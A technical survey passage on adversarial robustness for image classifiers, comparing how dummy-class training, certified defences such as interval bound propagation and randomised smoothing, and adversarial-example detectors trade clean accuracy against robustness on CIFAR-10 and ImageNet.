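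Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, found that different training methods fail on largely the same images. Up to 40% of CIFAR-10 test images, once attacked, fooled the network under every method they used. They concluded that a network should not be required to put a clean cat and an attacked cat in the same class. They therefore added a "dummy" class for each of the ten real ones. Training steers clean images mainly towards the real class and attacked images mainly towards its dummy. If the trained network assigns an image to the dummy cat class, the system answers "cat". In effect, the network contains a detector that corrects suspicious inputs instead of rejecting them.

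On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, plain adversarial training had 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding dummy classes raised these to 88.81% and 58.61%. An undefended ResNet-18 gets 93.02% clean accuracy, so the method appeared to close more than half of the clean-accuracy gap while improving robust accuracy by about 12 points.

AutoAttack was not designed for dummy classes. When Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive attack for them in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, robust accuracy fell by about half, from 58.61% to 29.52%, well below the 46.74% of plain adversarial training. It also fell when they combined dummy classes with two other training methods, to 39.83% and 31.32%. On CIFAR-100, dummy classes raised clean accuracy from the plain model's 56.56% to 70.71% but lowered robust accuracy from 25.02% to 10.55%.

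The gain in clean accuracy is real, because clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, but the new results change how much robust accuracy is lost in exchange. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, dummy classes raise clean accuracy by 5.9 points and lower robust accuracy by 17.2 points, which is the usual kind of trade-off. It may still suit someone who expects few attacks. By the average-accuracy formula, the model with dummy classes does better than the plain robust one when fewer than about a quarter of inputs are attacks. When fewer than about one in eight are attacks, the undefended network does better than either.

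The later, more modest method, by Wang and colleagues in 2026, concerns training images that the network labels correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual attack budget is enough to flip the label. In their experiments, changing the strength of the attack on these images during training barely affected the network's final robustness, but it did affect clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images badly damaged robustness.

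They therefore train with a weaker, fixed attack on the images near the boundary. They also add a loss term that compares two altered copies of the same image. It penalises the network when its prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. They want the network's internal representation of an image to change gradually as the image changes, while its final label stays the same.

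With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raises clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy rises from 87.49% to 87.54% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. When Wang and colleagues added their changes to a stronger existing method on PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Improving both is unusual in this field, but the gains are small. The ResNet-18 model's clean accuracy is still 9.3 points below that of its undefended counterpart, compared with 10.1 points for the plain robust model.

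These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, like the first figures for dummy classes. They are less suspect because the network keeps its ordinary ten outputs and the gain is about one point rather than twelve, but an adaptive attack would still be the proper test.

Extra data has helped far more than either method. The PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images, which is similar to the ResNet-18 in these experiments, has 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. Dummy classes seemed to achieve almost the same accuracies before Yu and colleagues tested them.

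## How much clean accuracy do certified defences cost?

The robust accuracies in the previous section all come from attacks, while certified defences use a proof instead. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255 in ℓ∞, the best certified networks label only about 55% of ordinary pictures correctly. Clean accuracy falls much less at smaller budgets, and one certified defence doesn't retrain the classifier at all.

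### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate for an input is a distance within which no change to the input can alter the model's label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct. A network that confidently labels a cat "truck" can have a valid certificate for "truck". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which the certificate covers the whole perturbation budget.

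A proof may fail on an input that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy can only underestimate robust accuracy. Attacks can only overestimate it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack varies widely. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2020, trained with CROWN-IBP, that has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its robustness at 8/255 is known almost exactly. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a network that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. That network may well be as robust as this result suggests, but their verifier, a program that searches for proofs, couldn't certify any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds.

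Exact proofs are hard because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size. Certified defences avoid this problem either by training a network that is easy to check or by building a classifier whose stability follows from its construction.

### Training on the worst output

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the basis of most certified training for ℓ∞ budgets. It starts with a box that contains every allowed version of an image, in which each colour value may lie up to ε above or below the original. It then works out a box that contains every possible output of the first layer, then the second, and so on. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the arithmetic. If a layer computes *Wx* + *b*, and the incoming box has centre *c* and half-width *r*, the outgoing box has

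centre *Wc* + *b* and half-width |*W*|*r*

where |*W*| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Between these layers, most networks apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so IBP does the same to the lower and upper ends of the box.

At the last layer, IBP takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest score, the network is provably robust on that image. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss on these worst-case scores. PGD searches for an input with high loss and so gives a lower bound on the worst loss, whereas IBP gives an upper bound.

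The bound is often much too high, because IBP treats the values inside a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose an input value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units both copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. The easiest way for training to shrink the boxes is to shrink the weights, which also makes the network less able to tell classes apart. This over-regularisation is the main reason for the lost clean accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites an extreme case, from an earlier method with different bounds, in which many of the network's weights became exactly zero.

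Training with tighter bounds has in practice given worse networks than IBP. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimise. Using less IBP has helped, as in MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the adversarial training loss, and SABR, which passes a smaller box, placed around an adversarial example, through the network. Neither loss is a true upper bound, so a slower verifier has to supply the proof after training. Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, combines IBP with a term that trains the network's predictions on attacked images to match an adversarially trained "teacher" network's predictions on clean ones.

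Reducing the weight on interval bound propagation (IBP) in AD-CERT steadily raised clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed. The older methods were therefore losing some clean accuracy without gaining any certified accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 network | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 53% |
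| Plain IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 8/255 | 52.59% | 35.09% | 45% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 43% |
| SortNet, a specialised design | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 42% |
| Plain IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% | 25% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 16% |
| SABR, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 2/255 | 81.96% | 64.11% | 14% |

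The last column is calculated with the earlier break-even formula, using RobustBench's undefended model (94.78% clean accuracy) as the reference. At 8/255, a detector on that model could reject 40% of ordinary inputs and still have higher end-to-end clean accuracy than any certified network in the table.

That reference is a much larger network than these, so part of the gap is not due to certification. Melis and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because each AD-CERT network has the same seven-layer design as its teacher. Clean accuracy falls from the teacher's 88.67% to 79.21% at 2/255, and from 73.55% to 53.69% at 8/255. These losses are in addition to any that adversarial training had already caused. Accuracy under AutoAttack also falls, by 4.0 and 5.3 points, so the certified network gains a proof of robustness but is somewhat easier to attack than its teacher.

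Giving up clean accuracy for a certificate at 8/255 is hard to justify on average accuracy alone. The 2024 adversarially trained record-holder has 93.68% clean accuracy, 39 points more than SortNet. Even if half of all inputs were attacks, SortNet's guaranteed average would be higher only if someone found an attack that cut the record-holder's robust accuracy from 73.71% to under 2%. A certificate makes more sense when someone needs a guarantee for a particular decision and the perturbation budget is small.

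Progress at the larger budget, 8/255, has nearly stopped. Kaulen and colleagues gave four methods the same automated tuning, with 300 trials per benchmark, and compared the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy that each could reach. All four performed about equally at 8/255, including plain IBP, the oldest. Recent methods did better at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, careful tuning brought MTL-IBP to 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 40.06% and 28.19% for AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues had compared AD-CERT with a less well tuned version of MTL-IBP.

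All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they tuned on separate images, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing instead builds stability into the system. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

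The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly coincide, so the vote can't change much, however strange the classifier is. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much it can change. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability *p*_A and the runner-up with probability *p*_B, the vote is certain to keep its winner for every change with an ℓ₂ length below

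*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Take σ = 0.5, with 90% of noisy copies labelled "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker with that budget could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each.

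Doubling the noise to σ = 1 would double the radius if the vote stayed at 90 to 10, but heavier noise hides more of the picture. If the vote slipped to 70 to 30, the radius would be only 0.52, and on harder pictures the wrong label would win, which lowers clean accuracy. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on such noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, which makes the original version of smoothing a model-modifying defence. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

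The system has to estimate the two probabilities from samples because it can't compute them exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which gave at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate and took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the system abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Clean accuracy with 100 copies was still 65%, only 2 points below the full figure, so most of the abstentions must have been on pictures that the system would have got wrong anyway.

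### Certificates without retraining

Denoised smoothing removes the need for a classifier trained on noisy images. It adds noise as before, then cleans each copy with a denoiser before classifying it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, as the denoiser. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were publicly available and used unchanged. Cohen and colleagues' theorem still applies because it makes no assumptions about how each noisy copy is labelled.

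| Noise σ | ImageNet clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.6% | 97.9% |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 49.5% |

The defended ImageNet figures come from 1,000 pictures, so they are uncertain by 2 or 3 points. The accuracy losses, unlike those of IBP, occur because denoised pictures are blurry and, when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model may fill in details that belong to a different class. Carlini and colleagues found that denoising in a single step usually worked better than the gradual process diffusion models use to generate pictures, because that process adds fresh noise along the way and adds more false detail.

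The certificates were the best of their time at small and medium budgets and remain strong, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its classifiers this way. The main alternative for ℓ₂ budgets is the Lipschitz network, whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs. Its certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2, which takes one run of the network to compute and involves no randomness. But the restriction on its layers makes complicated data hard to fit. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) enlarged these networks to as many as two billion weights, and both clean and certified accuracy improved.

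| ℓ₂ budget on ImageNet | Smoothing, classifier trained on noise (2019) | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (2022) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | – | – | 57.0% clean, 41.2% certified |
| 0.5 | 67% clean, 49% certified | 82.8% clean, 71.1% certified | – |
| 1 | 57% clean, 37% certified | 77.1% clean, 54.3% certified | 41.0% clean, 22.4% certified |
| 2 | 57% clean, 19% certified | 60.0% clean, 29.5% certified | – |
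| 3 | 44% clean, 12% certified | 60.0% clean, 13.1% certified | – |

On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt model, trained with extra synthetic images, has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 36/255. That is the highest clean accuracy of any certified network here, but the budget is tiny. Spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each value to change by about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale.

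The same conversion makes smoothing look better. A change of 2/255 in every colour value has an ℓ₂ length of 0.43, so any certificate for 0.5 covers it. At 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' unmodified classifier has 88.1% clean and 63.0% certified accuracy. AD-CERT, which was trained for exactly the 2/255 budget, has 79.21% and 65.08%. Smoothing gives almost the same certified accuracy with 9 points more clean accuracy, though it uses a far larger classifier trained on many more images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), which itself proposes a certified detector, also notes that certificates converted in this way can be state of the art. Smoothing loses this advantage at 8/255, where the length is 1.74. Even at 1.0, the best certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 was 36.4%, already below SortNet's.

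Denoised smoothing is a screening defence that leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but it lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.8 points at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. In Bunzel's benchmark, adversarial training for the same budget lowers clean accuracy by an average of 4.0 points against matched architectures, although it provides no proof of robustness. When Carlini and colleagues briefly trained the classifier on denoised images, its clean accuracy under denoised smoothing rose from 88.1% to 91.2%, and its certified accuracy at 0.5 rose from 63.0% to 65.5%.

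Certification also takes substantial computing time. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system denoises and classifies 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. On ImageNet, they used 10,000 copies per image and report 1.5 seconds per image with a batch size of 32. Each certificate would take about four hours if that figure is for one copy, or about eight minutes if it is for the whole batch.

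## How much clean accuracy do detectors cost?

A detector doesn't change the model's answers, so it reduces clean accuracy only through false alarms. In published tests on images, average false-alarm rates range from under 1% to over 20%.

### What the designs measure

Detectors differ mainly in what they measure to get a suspicion score.

Feature squeezing measures disagreement between the classifier's predictions on a picture *x* and on a simplified copy. Xu and colleagues add up how far the probability of each class moves:

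score(*x*) = ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(squeezed *x*)‖₁

Here *g* is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ (the L1 distance) is the sum of the absolute differences. If the probabilities go from 90% cat and 10% dog to 60% and 40%, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The score ranges from 0 to 2, reaching 2 when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. The classifier should still recognise an ordinary image of a cat in fewer colours, but a manipulation that relies on tiny pixel changes often stops working.

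On CIFAR-10 the detector makes three simplified copies of each picture. It rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels in the first, replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window in the second, and averages similar patches from different parts of the picture in the third. The final score is the largest of the three copies' scores, because different simplifications undo different attacks and the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. Xu and colleagues concede that taking the maximum may also raise the false-alarm rate, since it selects the simplification that most damages an ordinary picture. Setting the threshold to meet their 5% limit requires only ordinary pictures.

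MagNet detects manipulated pictures by measuring reconstruction error, as Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review with its own experiments. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, trained only on ordinary pictures. The autoencoder should rebuild ordinary pictures well and manipulated ones badly, so a large difference between a picture and its reconstruction is suspicious. MagNet can also compare the classifier's predictions on the two, which amounts to feature squeezing with a learned squeezer.

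Other detectors look inside the classifier. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, *h*, called its features. A Mahalanobis detector measures how far these lie from the average features μ of ordinary pictures in the nearest class:

(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, and dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little across ordinary pictures. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, a deviation of 0.3 adds 9 to the score in the first but only 0.09 in the second.

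Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a picture, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the picture's features. Doubling the search radius takes in about four times as many neighbours if the data lie on a surface, and about eight times as many if they fill a solid. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier learns from ordinary and attacked examples which LID values are suspicious.

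A detector can also be a separately trained network that learns a score from examples. Xu and colleagues describe two early versions. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to a middle layer of the classifier and trained it while keeping the classifier's weights frozen. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier and retrained it, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Only the Metzen version is a screening defence. Xu and colleagues write that it does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but that is true only if one ignores false alarms.

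### Feature squeezing with a 5% target

Xu and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence that the defence works, because the attacks in these tests were not designed to get around it. The results are still useful for measuring how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Dataset | False-alarm rate | Successful attacks caught | Classifier's clean accuracy | End-to-end clean accuracy |
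|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98% | 98.15% | 99.43% | 95.5–96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 84.53% | 94.84% | 89.9–94.8% |
| ImageNet | 8.33% | 85.94% | 68.36% | 60.0–68.4% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated with the bounds from the first section, and their width depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes. On MNIST the classifier gets only 0.57% of digits wrong, so nearly every false alarm has to fall on a correct answer. The detector therefore lowers accuracy by at least 3.4 points, even if it flags every digit the classifier gets wrong. In Xu and colleagues' own comparison, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits only slightly, so the detector probably lowers it more on this easy dataset at this threshold.

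On ImageNet the classifier gets almost a third of the pictures wrong, so the false alarms could in principle all fall on misclassified pictures and leave accuracy unchanged. But the false-alarm rate is 8.33%, well above the 5% target. Some of the excess may be chance, since Xu and colleagues set the threshold on about 450 ordinary pictures and tested it on about 450 others, and the overshoot is about two standard errors. Even if the true rate is 8.33%, it is still just below the 10% break-even rate against the average robust ImageNet model of the same architecture. The detector therefore keeps its advantage, but by much less than one would expect from its CIFAR-10 rate.

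The thresholds show why colour photographs are harder. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, so the detector raises an alarm if simplification moves as little as 0.15% of the probability from one class to another. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.14, so simplification has to move 57%. About one ordinary picture in twenty changes by that much, and the detector has to ignore smaller changes to stay near its target false-alarm rate.

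Most of this problem comes from the median filter, which disturbs ordinary pictures more than the other two squeezers do. Used alone with the same 5% target, it needs a threshold of 1.13, compared with 0.33 for colour rounding and 0.29 for patch averaging. It also disrupts attacks best, catching 83.6% of them by itself on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.5% for all three squeezers together.

Detectors miss many more attacks when they are set to raise fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the stricter setting from the first section has a false-alarm rate of 1.28% and rejects 365 fewer of every 10,000 ordinary pictures, but the share of attacks missed rises from 15% to 38%. The proportional increase is larger on MNIST, where cutting the false-alarm rate from 3.98% to 0.40% raises the share of missed attacks from about 2% to 21%.

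Xu and colleagues chose these lower false-alarm rates to match MagNet's. At those rates, MagNet caught more attacks than their detector on MNIST (95.6% against 78.8%) and fewer on CIFAR-10 (50.5% against 61.9%). Neither design is better in general, even against attackers who don't know a detector is in use.

The detection rates also depend on the mix of attacks. At the 5% setting on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught only 21% of successful attacks by the simplest method, which takes a single step, and 55% of those by its repeated version. It caught at least 77% for each of the other nine methods. A test with more of the simple attacks would have given a much lower average detection rate, with the same effect on ordinary users.

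### Eight detectors in the same tests

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same classifiers and attacks, again with attackers who didn't know about the detector. Their classifiers have a clean accuracy of 89.11% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives averages over attacks with full access to the classifier.

| Detector | What it measures | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-10: attacks caught | Tiny ImageNet: false alarms | Tiny ImageNet: attacks caught |
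|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Reconstruction error | 0.77% | 10.1% | 0.90% | 1.2% |
| KD+BU | Density of internal features, and the classifier's uncertainty | 3.94% | 46.3% | 1.89% | 30.6% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in prediction after simplification | 5.07% | 43.9% | 5.33% | 28.6% |
| NSS | Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 6.56% | 47.9% | 21.86% | 44.8% |
| LID | Spacing of neighbours among internal features | 9.99% | 67.1% | 8.10% | 45.9% |
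| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers on internal layers | 10.01% | 27.2% | – | – |
| NIC | Departure from usual activity in each layer | 10.08% | 78.7% | 10.09% | 100% |
| SFAD | Confidence and uncertainty of extra classifiers | 10.90% | 51.7% | 16.38% | 35.5% |

In tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing has almost the same false-alarm rate as in the original paper, but its detection rate is about half as high. They explain that these squeezers suit small distortions and that some of their attacks make larger ones. Because the operator sets the false-alarm rate using ordinary pictures, a designer can predict it more confidently than the detection rate, which depends on what attackers do.

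In these tests, MagNet flags few ordinary pictures, but it also detects few attacks. On Tiny ImageNet it flags 0.9% of ordinary pictures and 1.2% of attacked ones. A picture that an attack has changed only slightly has about the same reconstruction error as an ordinary one. The comparison slightly disadvantages MagNet, because its thresholds were meant to give 5% false alarms on both datasets but turned out much stricter. Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested only the detector, without the filter that MagNet applies to pictures that pass it.

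LID's 9.99% false-alarm rate is an average over very different detectors. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a separate version for each attack, and the rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0%, for a version that caught no attacks, to 24.7%. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 34.1%. The clean images were of the same kind each time, so how often a detector flagged them depended on the attack it was trained to detect.

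Four of the eight detectors reject about 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. If false alarms are independent of the classifier's mistakes, a 10% false-alarm rate would lower this classifier's end-to-end clean accuracy from 89.1% to about 80.2%. That is below the average for adversarially trained models of the same architecture, which need no detector to resist attacks. To match that average, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 8%.

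The true loss is probably smaller for DNR and SFAD, which reject pictures when confidence is low, because the classifier misclassifies 11% of pictures and many of the alarms may be on those. Both detectors also had a 10% target, and a lower one was possible, although DNR already catches few attacks at 10% and would catch even fewer with a lower target.

NIC looks like the exception, detecting 100% of attacks of every kind on Tiny ImageNet at a 10% false-alarm rate. But it missed about a fifth of attacks on CIFAR-10, which is an easier dataset. This is odd enough to be worth checking, because NIC may have been responding to something other than the attacks, such as a difference in how the two sets of pictures were prepared.

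### RADAR's claim to remove the trade-off

RADAR, a newer design from Lapid, Dubin and Sipper's *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier. The detector is a full image network of the same kind as the classifier, with its final layer changed to output one of two labels, ordinary or adversarial.

Training alternates between generating attacks and updating the detector. The attack looks for an image within the budget that misleads the classifier and passes the detector as ordinary. The detector then trains on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, each correctly labelled. Only the detector's weights change, and Lapid and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy "because the classifier is not modified".

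The reported results seem to show that RADAR doesn't lower clean accuracy. For all six classifiers tested on each of three datasets, clean accuracy is the same with and without RADAR to two decimal places. The smallest classifier, for example, has 92.40% on CIFAR-10 in both cases.

However, the only false-alarm rate they give for the main results is 5%, which they chose and call acceptable. Their measure of protection, SR@5, is the share of attacks that succeed when the threshold is set to that rate. At that setting, the detector rejects one ordinary picture in twenty. If the clean accuracies in the table counted those rejections, they could stay exactly the same only if every false alarm fell on a picture the classifier had already got wrong, in all 18 cases. It is much more likely that the table leaves out false alarms.

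RADAR's detector takes only the image as input and doesn't use the classifier's output, so it is reasonable to assume that its false alarms are independent of the classifier's errors. If false alarms count as errors, a 5% false-alarm rate lowers accuracy from 92.40% to 87.8%. The best of the six CIFAR-10 classifiers drops from 94.21% to 89.5%, about 4 points below the adversarially trained record-holder from 2024. For that classifier to match the record-holder, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

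RADAR may be able to reach such a rate. On CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it let only about 1% of attacks succeed on average, even when they were designed with knowledge of the detector (a later section examines how strong these attacks were). In a comparison with other detectors, raising RADAR's false-alarm rate from 5% to 50% improved robust accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Such a small gain suggests that the rate could also be set somewhat below 5% without losing much protection. However, Lapid and colleagues don't report results there, and low false-alarm rates are where feature squeezing lost so much.

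RADAR may also have the advantage of working with a better classifier than the one it was trained on. Lapid and colleagues tested their detectors with classifiers that hadn't been used to train them, and most pairings did nearly as well as the original ones. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Adding a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would leave about 94.5% end-to-end, just above the record-holder's 93.68%. So RADAR could plausibly reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, but it would still reduce it.

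### Why ROC-AUC can't settle the cost

Many detector papers summarise performance with ROC-AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

AUC averages over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, while an operator cares about a narrow range at the low end. Suppose one detector catches 99% of attacks with no false alarms but can't catch the rest at any useful threshold, and another catches nothing until it rejects 1% of ordinary pictures, after which it catches everything. Both have an AUC of 0.99. If false alarms are limited to 0.5%, the first detector catches 99% of attacks and the second catches none.

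More generally, suppose that a detector misses a share *m* of attacks at a false-alarm rate *f*. At every lower false-alarm rate it misses at least as many, so the area above the curve is at least *f* × *m*. Therefore

*m* ≤ (1 − AUC) / *f*

An AUC of 0.99 guarantees that a detector misses no more than 20% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 1% that bound rises to 100%. In the first section's example, the break-even false-alarm rate against the best robust CIFAR-10 model is about 1.2%, so even an AUC of 0.99 guarantees almost nothing about how many attacks the detector catches at that rate.

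Real detectors with similar AUCs also differ a lot. The recent example in the next table comes from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). The detector protects CLIP-type classifiers, which place pictures and text in a common space and label each picture by the closest text. It compares each picture with 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, food and so on. It then condenses the pattern of similarities, and how much that pattern shifts when the picture is changed slightly, into 43 numbers. A small network uses these numbers to classify the pattern as normal or abnormal.

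| Detector on CIFAR-10 | ROC-AUC | Attacks missed at about 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR, smallest network | 0.95 | 4% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.957 | 15% |
| Response profiles, category features only | 0.947 | 26% |
| Response profiles, full version | 0.987 | 7% |

The first three detectors in the table have nearly the same AUC, yet the share of attacks that get through varies from 4% to 26%. The tests used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. It does show that an operator can't work out from a detector's AUC what share of attacks will get through.

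Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported almost all their results as ROC-AUC, across three datasets, three classifiers and five kinds of attack. When they trained a detector for each attack, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. They fixed the false alarm rate at 5% in only one experiment, in which they removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed. The last two rows of the table come from that experiment, which used CIFAR-10, one classifier and one attack.

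The same experiment also reports accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If half the test pictures were attacks, these two numbers determine the false-alarm rate at the threshold the detector used. The full version would then catch 92% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%, while the version with only category features would catch 89% with a rate of about 14.7%. A detector can therefore have 87% accuracy on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked pictures while rejecting about one ordinary picture in seven.

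Ordinary users also wait longer. The full detector runs the classifier's image network on four versions of each picture and takes about 29 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre GPU. A simpler detector that uses only the classifier's confidence takes about 6 milliseconds. Checking one version instead of four reduces the time to 13 milliseconds but removes the measurements of how stable the pattern is, which improved detection more than any other single part.

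An operator who wants to attach a detector to the best available classifier may need to adapt the detector first. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a detector that reads a classifier's internal features, and replaces that classifier with a different one. Without adaptation, the detector worked badly, in some cases with an AUC below 0.5, because the new network's features don't mean the same things. After adaptation, the average AUC was 0.877, against 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The adapted detector also has to run both the old and the new classifier on every picture.

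These results also don't show how much the detector lowers clean accuracy. GraphRectify's evaluation protocol uses ROC-AUC as the main measure and includes detection accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but not a separate false-alarm rate. By the bound above, an AUC of 0.877 doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any attacks until the false-alarm rate exceeds 12.3%. The detection accuracy was about 0.7, which is consistent with any false-alarm rate from 0% to 60% if half the pictures were attacked.

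### Harmless but unusual pictures

All these false-alarm rates come from ordinary test pictures that resemble the ones used to set up the detector. Outside a benchmark, people also send dark, grainy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. A detector measures how far a picture departs from what is typical, so it may flag these pictures even when nobody has manipulated them.

A small shift in scores can greatly increase the false alarm rate because the threshold sits in the tail of the distribution. Suppose the scores of ordinary pictures follow a normal curve and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If some harmless change raises every score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to about 13%. A shift of a full standard deviation raises it to about 26%. Real scores aren't normally distributed, so these numbers are only an illustration, but the false alarm rate can grow several times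 over without any change in the attacks.

Of the detectors Aldahdooh and colleagues tested, NSS shows most clearly how the false-alarm rate can depend on the dataset. It uses statistics developed to judge the quality of photographs, based on how each pixel differs from its surroundings. Its false-alarm rate was 0.5% on house numbers cropped from street photographs, 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 21.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the last figure to the many noisy pictures in that dataset. This would be expected, because a measure of picture quality cannot separate a cheap camera's noise from an attacker's. Against some attacks on Tiny ImageNet, NSS did worse than guessing, flagging about 20% of the attacked pictures and 22% of the ordinary ones.

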